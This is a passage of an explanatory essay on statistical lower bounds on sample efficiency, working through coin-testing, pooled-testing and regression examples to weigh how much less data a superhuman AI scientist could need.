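# Statistical limits on how little data a superhuman scientific learner could need

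## What would it mean for a learner to need less data?

Data efficiency, which statisticians often call sample efficiency, measures how few observations a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy on a stated problem. The learner can be a scientist, a laboratory, a statistical procedure or an AI system. Since the 1940s, statisticians and information theorists have proved lower bounds for many problems. A lower bound is a number of observations below which no learner can reach the stated accuracy. For example, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 51% of the time. To tell which, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case, a learner that fixes the number of tosses in advance needs about 27,000 tosses, however intelligent it is.

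Some people expect future AI systems to learn far more from each observation than human scientists do, and so to make discoveries with much less experimental work. Whether they could depends partly on the statistical lower bounds on how much data any learner needs, and partly on which kind of data we count.

### Training data, practice data and new observations

People use "data efficiency" for at least three quantities, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

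One measure of how much data a learner needs is the amount it takes to train it from nothing. A leading language model needs tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to an estimate in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compared with about 200 million for a person growing up.

Needing less data can also mean that an already trained system needs less of it to learn a new skill. According to the same essay, AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, while a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post from 2026, objects that this compares the teenager's practice data with a driving system's entire training data. The teenager has already had nearly two decades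 of seeing and moving, which a system that starts from a blank network has to make up for in training. The researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to the post, agrees that the comparison is unfair but thinks a gap remains, because nobody has a general algorithm that could learn from games, videos and books for the equivalent of 18 years and then learn to drive in 30 hours.

Neither figure measures how many new observations a learner needs to establish a fact that nobody yet knows. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* illustrates this with a physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks. Another 180 textbooks would not give her a superhuman understanding of physics, because they mostly repeat what she knows. A student who needed only two textbooks would reach the frontier sooner but then face the same problem, because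 the next fact isn't in any textbook and someone has to make new observations to find it. The limits on a superhuman scientist apply mainly to this last step.

Training data and practice data still matter as evidence of how much a given learning method extracts from what it sees, and they supply the knowledge a system uses to interpret new observations. A system could learn very inefficiently from trillions of words and still gain enough knowledge from them to choose between two theories after only a few laboratory measurements.

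Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, offer a simple model of the possible savings in data. In this model, $f(d)$ is the performance a learner reaches with $d$ observations. Experience carried over from other problems acts like $c$ extra observations, so performance becomes $f(d + c)$. Choosing more informative observations acts like a multiplier, so performance becomes $f(a \cdot d)$, with $a$ greater than 1. When there are no relevant observations, the multiplier has no effect, but carried-over experience may still help.

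### The basic terms, with a coin

One example illustrates the rest of the vocabulary. A coin is either fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time, and the learner has to find out which.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | One recorded outcome | One toss, which comes up heads |
| Hypothesis class | The set of possible laws that the learner treats as candidates | Two candidates: 50 per cent heads or 80 per cent heads |
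| Prior | The probabilities the learner gives to the candidates before it sees the data | One half for each coin |
| Noise floor | The error that remains even when the learner knows the true law | Someone who knows the coin is the 80 per cent one, and always calls heads, is still wrong on 20 tosses in 100 |
| Bit | The information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely | A toss of the fair coin carries 1 bit, a toss of the 80 per cent coin 0.72 bits |
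| Mutual information | The average amount by which seeing the data reduces uncertainty about the unknown | "Which coin is it?" starts as 1 bit of uncertainty, and one toss removes 0.07 bits on average |
| KL divergence | A measure of how easily a learner can tell data from one probability distribution from data from another | 0.28 bits per toss between the 80 per cent coin and the fair one |

The mutual information is small because most of the information in a toss, which is at most one bit, is about how that particular toss fell and has no further use. One toss leaves the learner with a lot of doubt about which coin it has. A head raises its confidence in the 80 per cent coin from 50 to about 62 per cent, and a tail lowers it to about 29 per cent.

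Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities that two laws give to each outcome. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) defines it as the sum, over all outcomes $y$, of $P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$, where $P$ is the true law and $Q$ is the alternative. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence of the 80 per cent coin from the fair one is $0.8 \log_2 1.6 + 0.2 \log_2 0.4$, or about 0.28. For the 51 per cent coin from the opening example, it is about 0.0003. That problem takes so many tosses because the evidence per toss is nearly a thousand times weaker.

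The noise floor needs two qualifications. It limits prediction, and a learner can go on improving its knowledge of the law long after its predictions have stopped improving: with enough tosses it can pin down the coin's bias as finely as it likes and still miscall one toss in five. The floor also depends on what the learner is able to observe. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, point out that once a coin has left the finger, the laws of physics very nearly fix how it will land. Calling the outcome random mostly reflects ignorance of the starting conditions. A learner with a fast camera on the thumb would have a lower floor than one that sees only heads and tails. (Quantum events may be different, though Rathmanner and Hutter leave open that a better theory could remove that randomness too.)

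### Worst case, average case, one world

The number of observations a problem takes can depend on which law is true and on which cases happen to turn up, so a statement like "This problem takes 1,000 observations" is incomplete. In this section, a "world" is a law together with its supply of cases. Theorists give three kinds of guarantee.

- A worst-case guarantee holds for every world in a class. The standard one is the PAC bound, short for "probably approximately correct": with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner's error is at most $\epsilon$, whichever of the worlds is the real one.
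- An average-case guarantee weights the worlds by a prior and bounds the mean error.
- A single-world guarantee holds the world fixed and describes how the error falls there as observations accumulate. The speed may differ from world to world.

The choice can completely change how we judge a learner. Suppose a forager wants to know which mushroom species are poisonous, but a mushroom's looks give no hint. An expert labels each mushroom the forager finds. The forager memorises the labels and assumes any species not yet seen is harmless.

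Suppose the forest holds ten equally common species. After 100 finds, the chance that the next mushroom belongs to a species the forager has not seen is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The forager's error cannot be higher than that, so the method is excellent in this particular forest.

By a worst-case standard, nobody can learn which mushrooms are poisonous. The class of possible worlds includes a forest with a million equally common species, all of them poisonous. After 100 finds there, a forager using the same method has met at most 100 species and misjudges about 99.99 per cent of new mushrooms. No number of finds fixed in advance is enough, because the class always contains a forest with vastly more species. A cleverer forager would not do much better, because if each species is equally likely to be poisonous or safe, independently of the others, any guess about an unmet species is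 wrong half the time.

For the average case, suppose the prior gives 99 per cent probability to the ten-species forest and 1 per cent to the million-species one. The mean error after 100 finds is then about 1 per cent, nearly all of it from the million-species forest. So the same method, after the same 100 finds, has an error of almost 100 per cent if the guarantee is for the worst case, about 1 per cent if it is for the average case, and less than 0.003 per cent if it is for the ten-species forest alone.

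In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) object that the PAC standard lets the worst world change as the sample grows, whereas in practice the source of data usually stays the same. They studied yes-or-no classification without noise and asked how fast a single method can learn in every world of a class if the speed may vary with the world. They proved that, except in trivial classes, the error can fall in only three ways: exponentially, in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ observations, or at a rate that can be arbitrarily slow. For some problems that are unlearnable by the PAC standard, the error falls exponentially in every world.

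The exponential case is easy to see when the list of candidates is finite. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate laws and each false one gets at least 10 per cent of cases wrong. A given false law fits all $n$ observations with probability at most $0.9^n$, so the chance that any false law fits them all is at most $1000 \times 0.9^n$. This bound is 2.7 per cent after 100 observations and below one in a million after 200.

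Jeon and Van Roy make a related criticism of the usual worst-case bounds. They compare two problems in which each observation consists of many measured features and a label. In one, the label depends only on the first feature, and in the other it depends on all of them. The first problem ought to be easier, but the bounds are identical for both because they depend on the hypothesis class and not on how the features actually determine the label.

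The meaning of a lower bound therefore depends on its type. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (2026) explains that a proof of a worst-case lower bound may pick a new hard world for each sample size, whereas a proof for a single world must find one that stays hard as the sample grows. A worst-case bound constrains a superhuman scientist only to the extent that the scientist cannot rule out the hard worlds.

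Single-world guarantees have their own weakness, because for any one world, a learner that happens to start out believing the truth needs no data. Bousquet and colleagues rule this out by requiring the same method to succeed in every world of the class. Even so, the forager cannot know beforehand how fast learning will go, because that depends on how many species the forest holds.

### Why mathematics does not test these limits

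All of this concerns induction, which means drawing general or predictive conclusions from observations that don't logically guarantee them. Deduction derives what already follows from given premises. In Rathmanner and Hutter's comparison, deduction starts from axioms, applies a rule of logic (from "A" and "if A then B", conclude "B") and ends with theorems, while induction starts from a prior, updates it on data using Bayes' rule and ends with degrees of belief. More data can overturn a degree of belief but not a valid proof.

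AI systems have recently done very well at deduction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematics. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, explains that Lean tests whether each step follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof's steps with several checking programs. The proof required no measurements, so lower bounds on observations did not apply to it, and it is not evidence that those bounds are weak.

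The obstacle in a problem like that is computation. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The map already determines the answer, but checking every route through a couple of hundred cities would outlast the universe. A faster or cleverer reasoner can make progress on such a problem without new observations. Science contains many such problems, because working out what a theory predicts is deduction, and a scientist who does it badly wastes data.

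### The dispute

One side holds that finite data limit what any intelligence can infer, and that for many questions the limit is close to what has already been achieved. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* gives the example of someone who has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No mind can work out the sex of the third from that statement. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, adds that for most tasks of interest the relevant data don't exist, so using data more efficiently wouldn't help. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the milder position that intelligence has diminishing returns. In an interview that a reader quotes under the post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, he says that in biology "you just have to try things". (Amodei also has laws and drug approval in mind, which slow a scientist down without limiting what the data can show.)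 The other side agrees that a limit exists but puts it far above anything yet achieved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, once suggested that a superintelligence could think of general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the more sober case that existing data often already contain the answer. For example, Einstein's theory accounted for a drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had recorded before the theory existed. The sibling and orbit examples are both fair, and the two sides disagree over how many open questions in science resemble each.

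## How much can one observation tell any learner?

Most data, unlike the statement about the three siblings, carry some information about the question, but only a limited amount. Several theorems quantify that limit, and they hold for every method of analysis, including those not yet invented.

### Analysis cannot add information

The most general of these theorems is the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be the unknown fact about the world, $D$ the data and $C$ the conclusion that a learner draws from the data. Then

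$$I(W;C) \le I(W;D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The proof is short. The conclusion depends on the world only through the data, so someone who already has the data learns nothing more about $W$ from $C$. The data and the conclusion together are therefore exactly as informative as the data alone, and the conclusion by itself can't be more informative than the pair. Take the coin that is either fair or lands heads 80 per cent of the time. One toss carries 0.07 bits about which coin it is, so any report on that toss carries at most 0.07 bits, whoever writes it.

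The limit covers all the information the learner has, including what it knew beforehand. An expert can see more in an X-ray than a layman without violating the inequality, because the expert also brings data from thousands of earlier X-rays. The limit still applies when the learner uses earlier results to choose each experiment. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) gives a version for this case, in which the total information is still at most the sum of what the individual observations contribute.

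How much a better analyst can gain from existing data therefore depends on how much information the usual analysis discards. For coin tosses, the usual analysis counts the heads and discards nothing, because the count retains all the information about the coin's bias. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, compares it with an estimate that uses only the first of $n$ tosses. Switching to the total number of heads divides the variance of the estimate (its average squared distance from its mean) by $n$, and no further improvement of this kind is possible.

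The inequality's main weakness as a limit on real learners is that it ignores computing time. The data may determine an answer that no learner has time to compute, such as the shortest route through a long list of cities. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* calls everything that follows from the data the "maximum inference", and its author thinks real systems fall far short of it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) goes further and defines a measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn. By that measure, computation can create information. This is compatible with the data-processing inequality, which describes an observer with unlimited computing power. A superhuman reasoner could get closer to the maximum than people do but could not exceed it.

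*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI systems that train on their own output. Such a system may make its existing information easier to use, but it gains no new information about the outside world. The inequality also applies to a learner whose prior favours simple explanations.

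### A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit

Suppose an observation has only two possible outcomes, and the learner thinks "yes" has probability $p$. The answer then carries, on average,

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

bits. This is largest when $p$ is one half, and there it equals 1. Some of that may be noise, as with the coin, so one bit is a ceiling on what the answer reveals about the world.

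A single outcome can yield far more information than an observation yields on average. *Information Content*, a set of notes on a textbook by the physicist David MacKay, gives the example of a ship hidden in one square of an eight-by-eight grid. A first shot that hits yields 6 bits, since it picks out one square from 64. But a hit has only a 1 in 64 chance, and a miss yields about 0.02 bits, so the shot yields about 0.12 bits on average. A player who could instead ask "Is it in the left half?" would get exactly one bit, and six questions that each halve the remaining squares always find the ship. No strategy of yes-or-no questions can find it in fewer than six on average.

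There is another way to see this when the hypotheses are deterministic, meaning that each one predicts a definite "yes" or "no". Let $p$ be the total probability of the hypotheses that predict "yes". With probability $p$ the answer is "yes", which eliminates the others and so removes a share $1-p$ of the probability. With probability $1-p$ the answer is "no", which removes a share $p$. The expected share removed is

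$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is at most one half. A surprising result can remove far more. If hypotheses with a combined probability of 1 per cent predict "yes" and the answer is "yes", 99 per cent of the probability goes at a stroke. The learner should expect this only one time in a hundred, though, and on average the experiment removes about 2 per cent. A scientist who looks back at a famous experiment that overturned a theory sees the 99 per cent and not the many similar experiments that came out as expected.

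With noisy hypotheses nothing gets eliminated outright. Each answer only shifts the probabilities.

The one-bit rule applies only to yes-or-no observations. An instrument with 1,000 distinguishable readings can yield up to about 10 bits per reading, and a photograph can hold millions of bits, although most are usually irrelevant to the question.

In pre-training, a language model predicts each token of a text and is then given the correct one. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay from the Oxford research group AIGI, estimates that a token provides at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits for most of it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and gets a score. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), the score is often a single pass or fail after an attempt of hundreds of thousands of tokens. Such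 a score provides at most one bit, and usually less. If the model passes one attempt in 1,000, the average is about 0.01 bits. The essay *bits per sample* finds that reinforcement learning yields about as much per sample as pre-training only near the end of training, when the model is already fairly good at the task. A better learning algorithm could make fuller use of the one bit, but getting more than one bit per attempt would require a more detailed score than pass or fail.

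### Choosing among many candidates

Suppose exactly one of $M$ candidate laws is true and all are equally likely at the start. Fano's inequality is a lower bound on the probability $P_e$ that the learner picks the wrong one:

$$P_e \ge 1 - \frac{I + 1}{\log_2 M},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, in bits, between the data and the true candidate.

The learner starts with $\log_2 M$ bits of uncertainty. After it names a candidate, finding out whether that candidate is right provides at most one bit. If the candidate is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, identifying the true one takes at most another $\log_2 M$ bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $1 + P_e \log_2 M$ bits, and the data must have supplied the rest.

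Scarlett and Cevher apply the inequality to pooled testing, in which a laboratory mixes samples from several people and tests the mixture, which is positive if at least one of them is infected. Suppose 10 people out of 1,000 are infected and every group of ten is equally likely. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ such groups, or 77.8 bits of uncertainty. To identify the right group with at most a 5 per cent chance of error, the laboratory needs $0.95 \times 77.8 - 1$, or about 72.9 bits. Each test gives at most one bit, so the laboratory needs at least 73 tests. If each test gives the wrong result 10 per cent of the time, it gives at most 0.53 bits, and the laboratory needs at least 138 tests.

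For error-free tests the bound is slightly too weak. Seventy-seven tests have fewer possible patterns of results than there are groups, so the laboratory needs at least 78. Testing everyone separately takes about 1,000 tests. A cleverer experimenter could therefore save many tests, but can't cut the number by more than a factor of about 13.

### Telling two laws apart

With only two candidates, this form of Fano's inequality is useless, because its right-hand side is never above zero. A method that goes back to the statistician Lucien Le Cam works better. Any test amounts to a list $A$ of data sets on which the learner will answer "law $Q$" rather than "law $P$". Let $P(A)$ and $Q(A)$ be the probabilities of this list under the two laws. The learner wrongly answers $Q$ with probability $P(A)$ and wrongly answers $P$ with probability $1 - Q(A)$. These error probabilities sum to $1 - (Q(A)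 - P(A))$. The largest possible value of $Q(A) - P(A)$ is the total variation distance between the laws, so no test can bring the sum below one minus this distance.

Total variation distance is awkward to work out for long series of observations. KL divergence is easier, because for independent observations it simply adds up: $n$ observations have $n$ times the divergence of one. Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, explains how an inequality that Jean Bretagnolle and Catherine Huber published in 1978 connects the two. In its simplest form, it gives

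$$\alpha + \beta \ge \tfrac{1}{2} e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two error probabilities and KL is the divergence per observation, here with natural logarithms.

The divergence between a fair coin and one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time is 0.00020004 nats per toss, which is the earlier figure of about 0.0003 bits. For the two error probabilities to sum to at most 0.1, $n$ must be at least $\ln 5 / 0.00020004$, or about 8,046 tosses, though the best test with a 5 per cent error each way needs about 27,000.

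In 8,046 tosses, a fair coin gives 4,023 heads on average and the other coin about 4,103, but either count typically differs from its average by about 45. The best test picks the coin whose average is closer to the count, and it is wrong about 18 per cent of the time with either coin. With 27,000 tosses, the averages are 270 heads apart and the typical deviation is only 82, so each error rate falls to 5 per cent.

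The bound is too low mainly because KL divergence measures how fast evidence builds up on average. A learner that fixes the number of tosses in advance needs enough to cover the unlucky runs in which evidence builds up slowly. A learner that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs those extra tosses only when a run is slow. Garivier (2023), in *Information tools for analyzing tests*, derives a bound for such learners. For these coins, with a 5 per cent error each way, it gives an average of at least 13,200 tosses. A learner can come very close to this by stopping when one coin would have been 19 times as likely as the other to produce the record so far. Stopping early therefore roughly halves the average number of tosses, and Garivier shows that the saving approaches a factor of four as the permitted error shrinks.

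The difference between 8,046 and 13,200 comes from approximations in the proof. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) improves the one half in the formula to about 0.69, which raises the bound from 8,046 to about 9,700. A lower bound can be true and still be several times too low, so a gap between a bound and current practice doesn't prove that a better method exists.

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that the best test for deciding between two laws compares how probable each law made the data. For coins, this means counting heads. A superintelligence that had only the record of tosses could not improve on this test, so it would do what a first-year statistics student does and be wrong just as often.

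Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, work out, to within a constant factor, how many observations the best test needs to distinguish any two fully specified laws. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) narrows this to a factor of about four when the permitted error is small.

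Pensia and colleagues also found that the number of observations needed can depend heavily on which law the learner thought unlikely. Suppose a drug either never causes a certain reaction or causes it in 1 per cent of patients. The learner gives one of these laws a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and wants an overall chance of error of at most 1 in 10,000. If the unlikely law is that the drug causes the reaction, 230 patients are enough. A single reaction proves that law, and if the law is true, 230 patients give a 90 per cent chance of seeing one. If the unlikely law is that the drug never causes the reaction, the learner needs 917 patients without one.

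The number of observations needed also depends heavily on how different the laws are. For coins that are nearly fair, KL divergence grows with the square of the difference in their chances of heads, so telling a 50 per cent coin from a 60 per cent coin takes about a hundredth as many tosses as telling 50 from 51. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) applies the same mathematics to tests in which people compare the answers of two AI systems. Each judgment provides about 100 times as much evidence on a question where 60 per cent of people prefer one system as on a question where 51 per cent do.

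### Measuring a number

Often the unknown is a quantity, such as the mass of a particle, and the learner wants to know how precisely the data can fix it. The Cramér-Rao bound, from the 1940s, answers this for estimates that are unbiased, meaning that they average out to the true value whatever that value is. With $n$ independent observations,

$$\text{variance of the estimate} \ge \frac{1}{n\,\mathcal{I}(\theta)}.$$

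Here $\theta$ is the true value and $\mathcal{I}(\theta)$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the outcome probabilities are to a small change in $\theta$. It equals the squared slope of the logarithm of each outcome's probability as $\theta$ changes, averaged over the outcomes.

For a coin with probability $\theta$ of heads, the Fisher information per toss is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. The variance of an unbiased estimate of $\theta$ from $n$ tosses is therefore at least $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, and the observed share of heads achieves this minimum. The typical error is the square root of the variance. For a nearly fair coin, it is 0.01 after 2,500 tosses and 0.005 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as much data, and gaining one more decimal place takes a hundred times as much. The same limit applies to an ideal learner. More informative measurements can let it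 start with a smaller error, but once its estimates reach the bound, its error can't fall any faster with $n$.

In *Why Bigger Training Sets Must Yield Diminishing Returns*, Stone (2025) expresses this in bits. After $n$ observations, the next one adds at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{n+1}{n}$ bits, which is half a bit for the second observation and about 0.007 bits for the 101st. Stone presents this as a speed limit for all AI systems, but derives it for the average of a set of measurements. The limit doesn't hold for every kind of learning. In the search for the hidden ship, the sixth halving question yields as much information as the first.

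One condition of the Cramér-Rao bound that matters in practice is that the estimate is unbiased. A learner that always estimates a coin's chance of heads as 50 per cent has no variance, and if the coin is fair it has no error either. Always giving the same answer is a poor method, but an estimate that leans mildly towards plausible values can have a smaller average error than any unbiased one. *A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds, and Consequences for Log-Concave Priors* (2019) adds that for some problems no unbiased estimate exists.

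The other condition is that the model is regular, which roughly means that the probabilities of the outcomes change smoothly with the unknown quantity. This fails when a learner is trying to find an unknown maximum and measurements are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and that maximum. The largest of $n$ measurements estimates the maximum with an error proportional to $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes only twice the data. Problems with a sharp edge like this are exceptions to the fourfold rule for both people and machines.

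Bayesian versions of the bound drop the requirement that the estimate is unbiased. The best known is the van Trees inequality, which Gassiat and Stoltz (2024), in *The van Trees inequality in the spirit of Hájek and Le Cam*, prove under weaker smoothness conditions than earlier authors had used. It averages the squared error over a prior for $\theta$. For $n$ independent observations,

$$\text{average squared error} \ge \frac{1}{n\,\overline{\mathcal{I}} + \mathcal{I}_{\text{prior}}},$$

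where $\overline{\mathcal{I}}$ is the average Fisher information per observation and $\mathcal{I}_{\text{prior}}$ measures how sharply the prior is concentrated. Any estimate, biased or not, obeys it.

The formula measures prior knowledge and data in the same units. Suppose a learner's prior for a coin's bias is a bell curve around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The prior contributes about 10,000 units of information and each toss about 4, so the prior is equivalent to around 2,500 tosses. After 2,500 real tosses, the lower limit on the typical error is 0.7 percentage points with the prior and 1 percentage point without it. After a million tosses, the prior makes almost no difference. The bound covers every method of estimation, but only for the prior it assumes. *Information-driven design of imaging systems* (2024) points out that a different prior gives a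 different limit.

The van Trees inequality requires the prior to fall smoothly to zero at the ends of its range, so it doesn't apply to a prior that treats all values between two limits as equally likely. *A Family of Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bounds* gives a version that covers such priors.

### What the bounds hold fixed

All the numbers in this section depend on a fixed measuring process. A learner that could film the toss, instead of seeing only heads or tails, would face a different problem with a lower bound that might be much smaller.

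The calculations also assume that the learner knows the noise exactly. Real scientists often don't, so they are worse off than the bounds suggest. Suppose the person who records the tosses may misread one tail in 50 as a head. If so, a fair coin produces a record with 51 per cent heads. A learner that doesn't know whether this is happening can't tell from any number of tosses whether the coin is biased or the recorder is misreading them. More data reduce random error but not this kind, so the learner needs a separate check on the recorder.

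The bound also assumes a fixed question. If two theories differ by one per cent on one quantity and by 20 per cent on another, a physicist choosing between them may not need to measure the first. The bound for that measurement would still be correct, but the physicist would have no reason to make the measurement.

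## How much data does a learner need if it knows only the broad type of law?

A learner that only has to tell two coins apart or measure one number already knows nearly everything about the law. Scientists often know much less. A chemist may know only that the yield of a reaction changes smoothly with temperature, pressure and eight other settings, or that some combination of a compound's features makes it toxic. The hypothesis class is then very large, and how much data the chemist needs depends mostly on its size.

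### Minimax risk

To compare methods over a whole class of laws, statisticians usually judge each method by the law on which it does worst. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class, $f$ the true law and $\hat f$ the learner's estimate of it from $n$ observations. The minimax risk is

$$R_n = \inf_{\hat f}\; \sup_{f \in \mathcal F}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\hat f - f\|^2 .$$

Here $\|\hat f - f\|^2$ is the squared error averaged over the inputs, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the randomness in the data. The supremum selects the law on which a method does worst, and the infimum selects the method with the smallest worst-case error. The minimax rate is how fast $R_n$ falls as $n$ grows. Establishing it requires proving that some method achieves the rate and that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

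Suppose the law is a weighted sum of $d$ measured quantities and only the weights are unknown. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the minimax risk, which is the lowest worst-case expected squared error any learner can achieve, is about $\sigma^2 d/n$ after $n$ observations. With ten weights and a variance of 1, a squared error of 0.01 takes about 1,000 observations, and half that error takes 2,000. Jeon, Zhu and Van Roy (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning*, note that for problems like this one, the number of unknowns predicts quite accurately how much data a learner needs in practice.

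Now suppose the learner knows only that the law is a smooth function of $p$ inputs. Statisticians measure smoothness by a number $b$. If $b = 1$, the output can change by at most a fixed amount per unit of input, and if $b = 2$, the same is true of its slope. The minimax risk then falls in proportion to

$$n^{-2b/(2b+p)},$$

so halving the squared error takes $2^{(2b+p)/2b}$ times as much data.

| What the learner knows about the law | Squared error falls as | Data needed to halve it |
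|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of $d$ quantities | $d/n$ | 2 times |
| Smooth with $b=1$, 1 input | $n^{-2/3}$ | 2.8 times |
| Smooth with $b=1$, 10 inputs | $n^{-1/6}$ | 64 times |
| Smooth with $b=5$, 10 inputs | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times |
| Smooth with $b=1$, 100 inputs | $n^{-1/51}$ | About $2 \times 10^{15}$ times |

Statisticians call this the curse of dimensionality. If each of ten settings can be low or high, there are 1,024 combinations, and with 100 settings there are about $10^{30}$. A learner that doesn't know how the combinations are related needs data on each of them. A smoother law takes less data to learn because each measurement gives more information about the region around it.

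### Why no method can beat the rate

The proof uses a set of laws that all belong to the class but that the data barely distinguish. Dividing the range of each input into $k$ equal parts gives $k^p$ cells. Each law has either a small bump or a small dip in each cell, so there are $2^{k^p}$ such laws. A measurement in one cell gives no information about the others.

Smoothness limits a bump's height to a constant multiple of $k^{-b}$, because a taller bump would rise too steeply. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) gives a formula for the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence the data supply for telling two laws apart. With normally distributed noise, it is $n/(2\sigma^2)$ times the squared distance between the laws. Each cell gets about $n/k^p$ measurements, so the evidence about its bump is proportional to $n k^{-p} k^{-2b}$.

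If $k$ is about $n^{1/(2b+p)}$, that quantity stays constant as $n$ grows, and the learner mistakes bumps for dips in a fixed share of the cells. Each mistake produces a squared error proportional to $k^{-2b}$, which equals $n^{-2b/(2b+p)}$, the rate in the table.

Suppose a law has ten inputs that each run from 0 to 1, its output changes by at most 1 per unit of input, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each input's range into five gives 9,765,625 cells, each of which could contain a bump at most 0.1 high or a dip at most 0.1 deep. Telling a bump from a dip with a 5 per cent chance of error would take about 271 measurements, even if every measurement fell on the tip. Doing this for all the cells would take more than 2.6 billion measurements.

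A more general version of the proof uses Fano's inequality and does not need bumps. *Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (2024) starts with any large set of candidates in which every two differ by at least $\varepsilon$. If the data carry much less information than is needed to identify one candidate, no method can reliably get closer to the truth than about $\varepsilon$. *Minimaxity in Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2026) applies the same argument to data that may also contain corrupted measurements. Corruption can only make the problem harder, so a lower bound for clean data still holds.

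### Yes-or-no rules and the VC dimension

Many scientific problems involve finding a rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as toxic and harmless compounds. An infinite class of such rules can still be easy to learn, so counting the rules doesn't show how much data a learner needs. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is a better measure. It is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

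Suppose a drug is harmful from some unknown dose upwards. The class can label any single dose either way, but no threshold makes the lower of two doses harmful and the higher one harmless, so the VC dimension is 1. If the drug instead works only between two unknown doses, the class can label any two doses in all four ways. It can't make the lowest and highest of three doses effective and the middle one ineffective, so the VC dimension is 2. The class of rules that output "yes" when a weighted sum of 1,000 features exceeds some threshold has a VC dimension of 1,001. If a forest has $N$ mushroom species whose looks give no hint of poison, the VC dimension is $N$.

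The VC dimension often equals the number of unknown quantities, but not always. The rule "yes if $\sin(\omega x)$ is positive" has only one unknown, $\omega$, but its VC dimension is infinite because a fast enough wave can fit any labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

For a class of VC dimension $d$ that contains the true rule, with no noise in the labels, the number of examples a PAC learner needs is of order

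$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of exceeding it. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, credits the part of the lower bound that involves $d$ to Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant, who proved in 1989 that a learner needs at least $(d-1)/(32\epsilon)$ examples when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/8 and $\delta$ at most 1/100. With 1,000 weighted features and a permitted error of 1 per cent, that is 3,125 examples.

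The argument resembles the one with bumps. Take $d$ cases that the class can label in every possible way, and let a coin toss decide each label. Let one case be very common and let the others share a total probability of $8\epsilon$ equally. After $(d-1)/(32\epsilon)$ examples, the learner has met rare cases $(d-1)/4$ times on average, so it has usually seen at most half of them. It is wrong on about half of the rare cases it has not seen, which gives an error of about $2\epsilon$ or more.

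For decades, the best methods known needed more data than this by a factor that grew with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Hanneke removed the factor with a learner that trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote. Larsen (2022) then proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that bagging also avoids the factor. Most undergraduate machine learning courses teach bagging, a 1996 method that trains classifiers on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote. A superintelligence that knew only the class, and had to handle every rule in it and every source of cases, could therefore need less data than bagging by at most a constant factor.

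### When the labels are noisy or the true rule is missing

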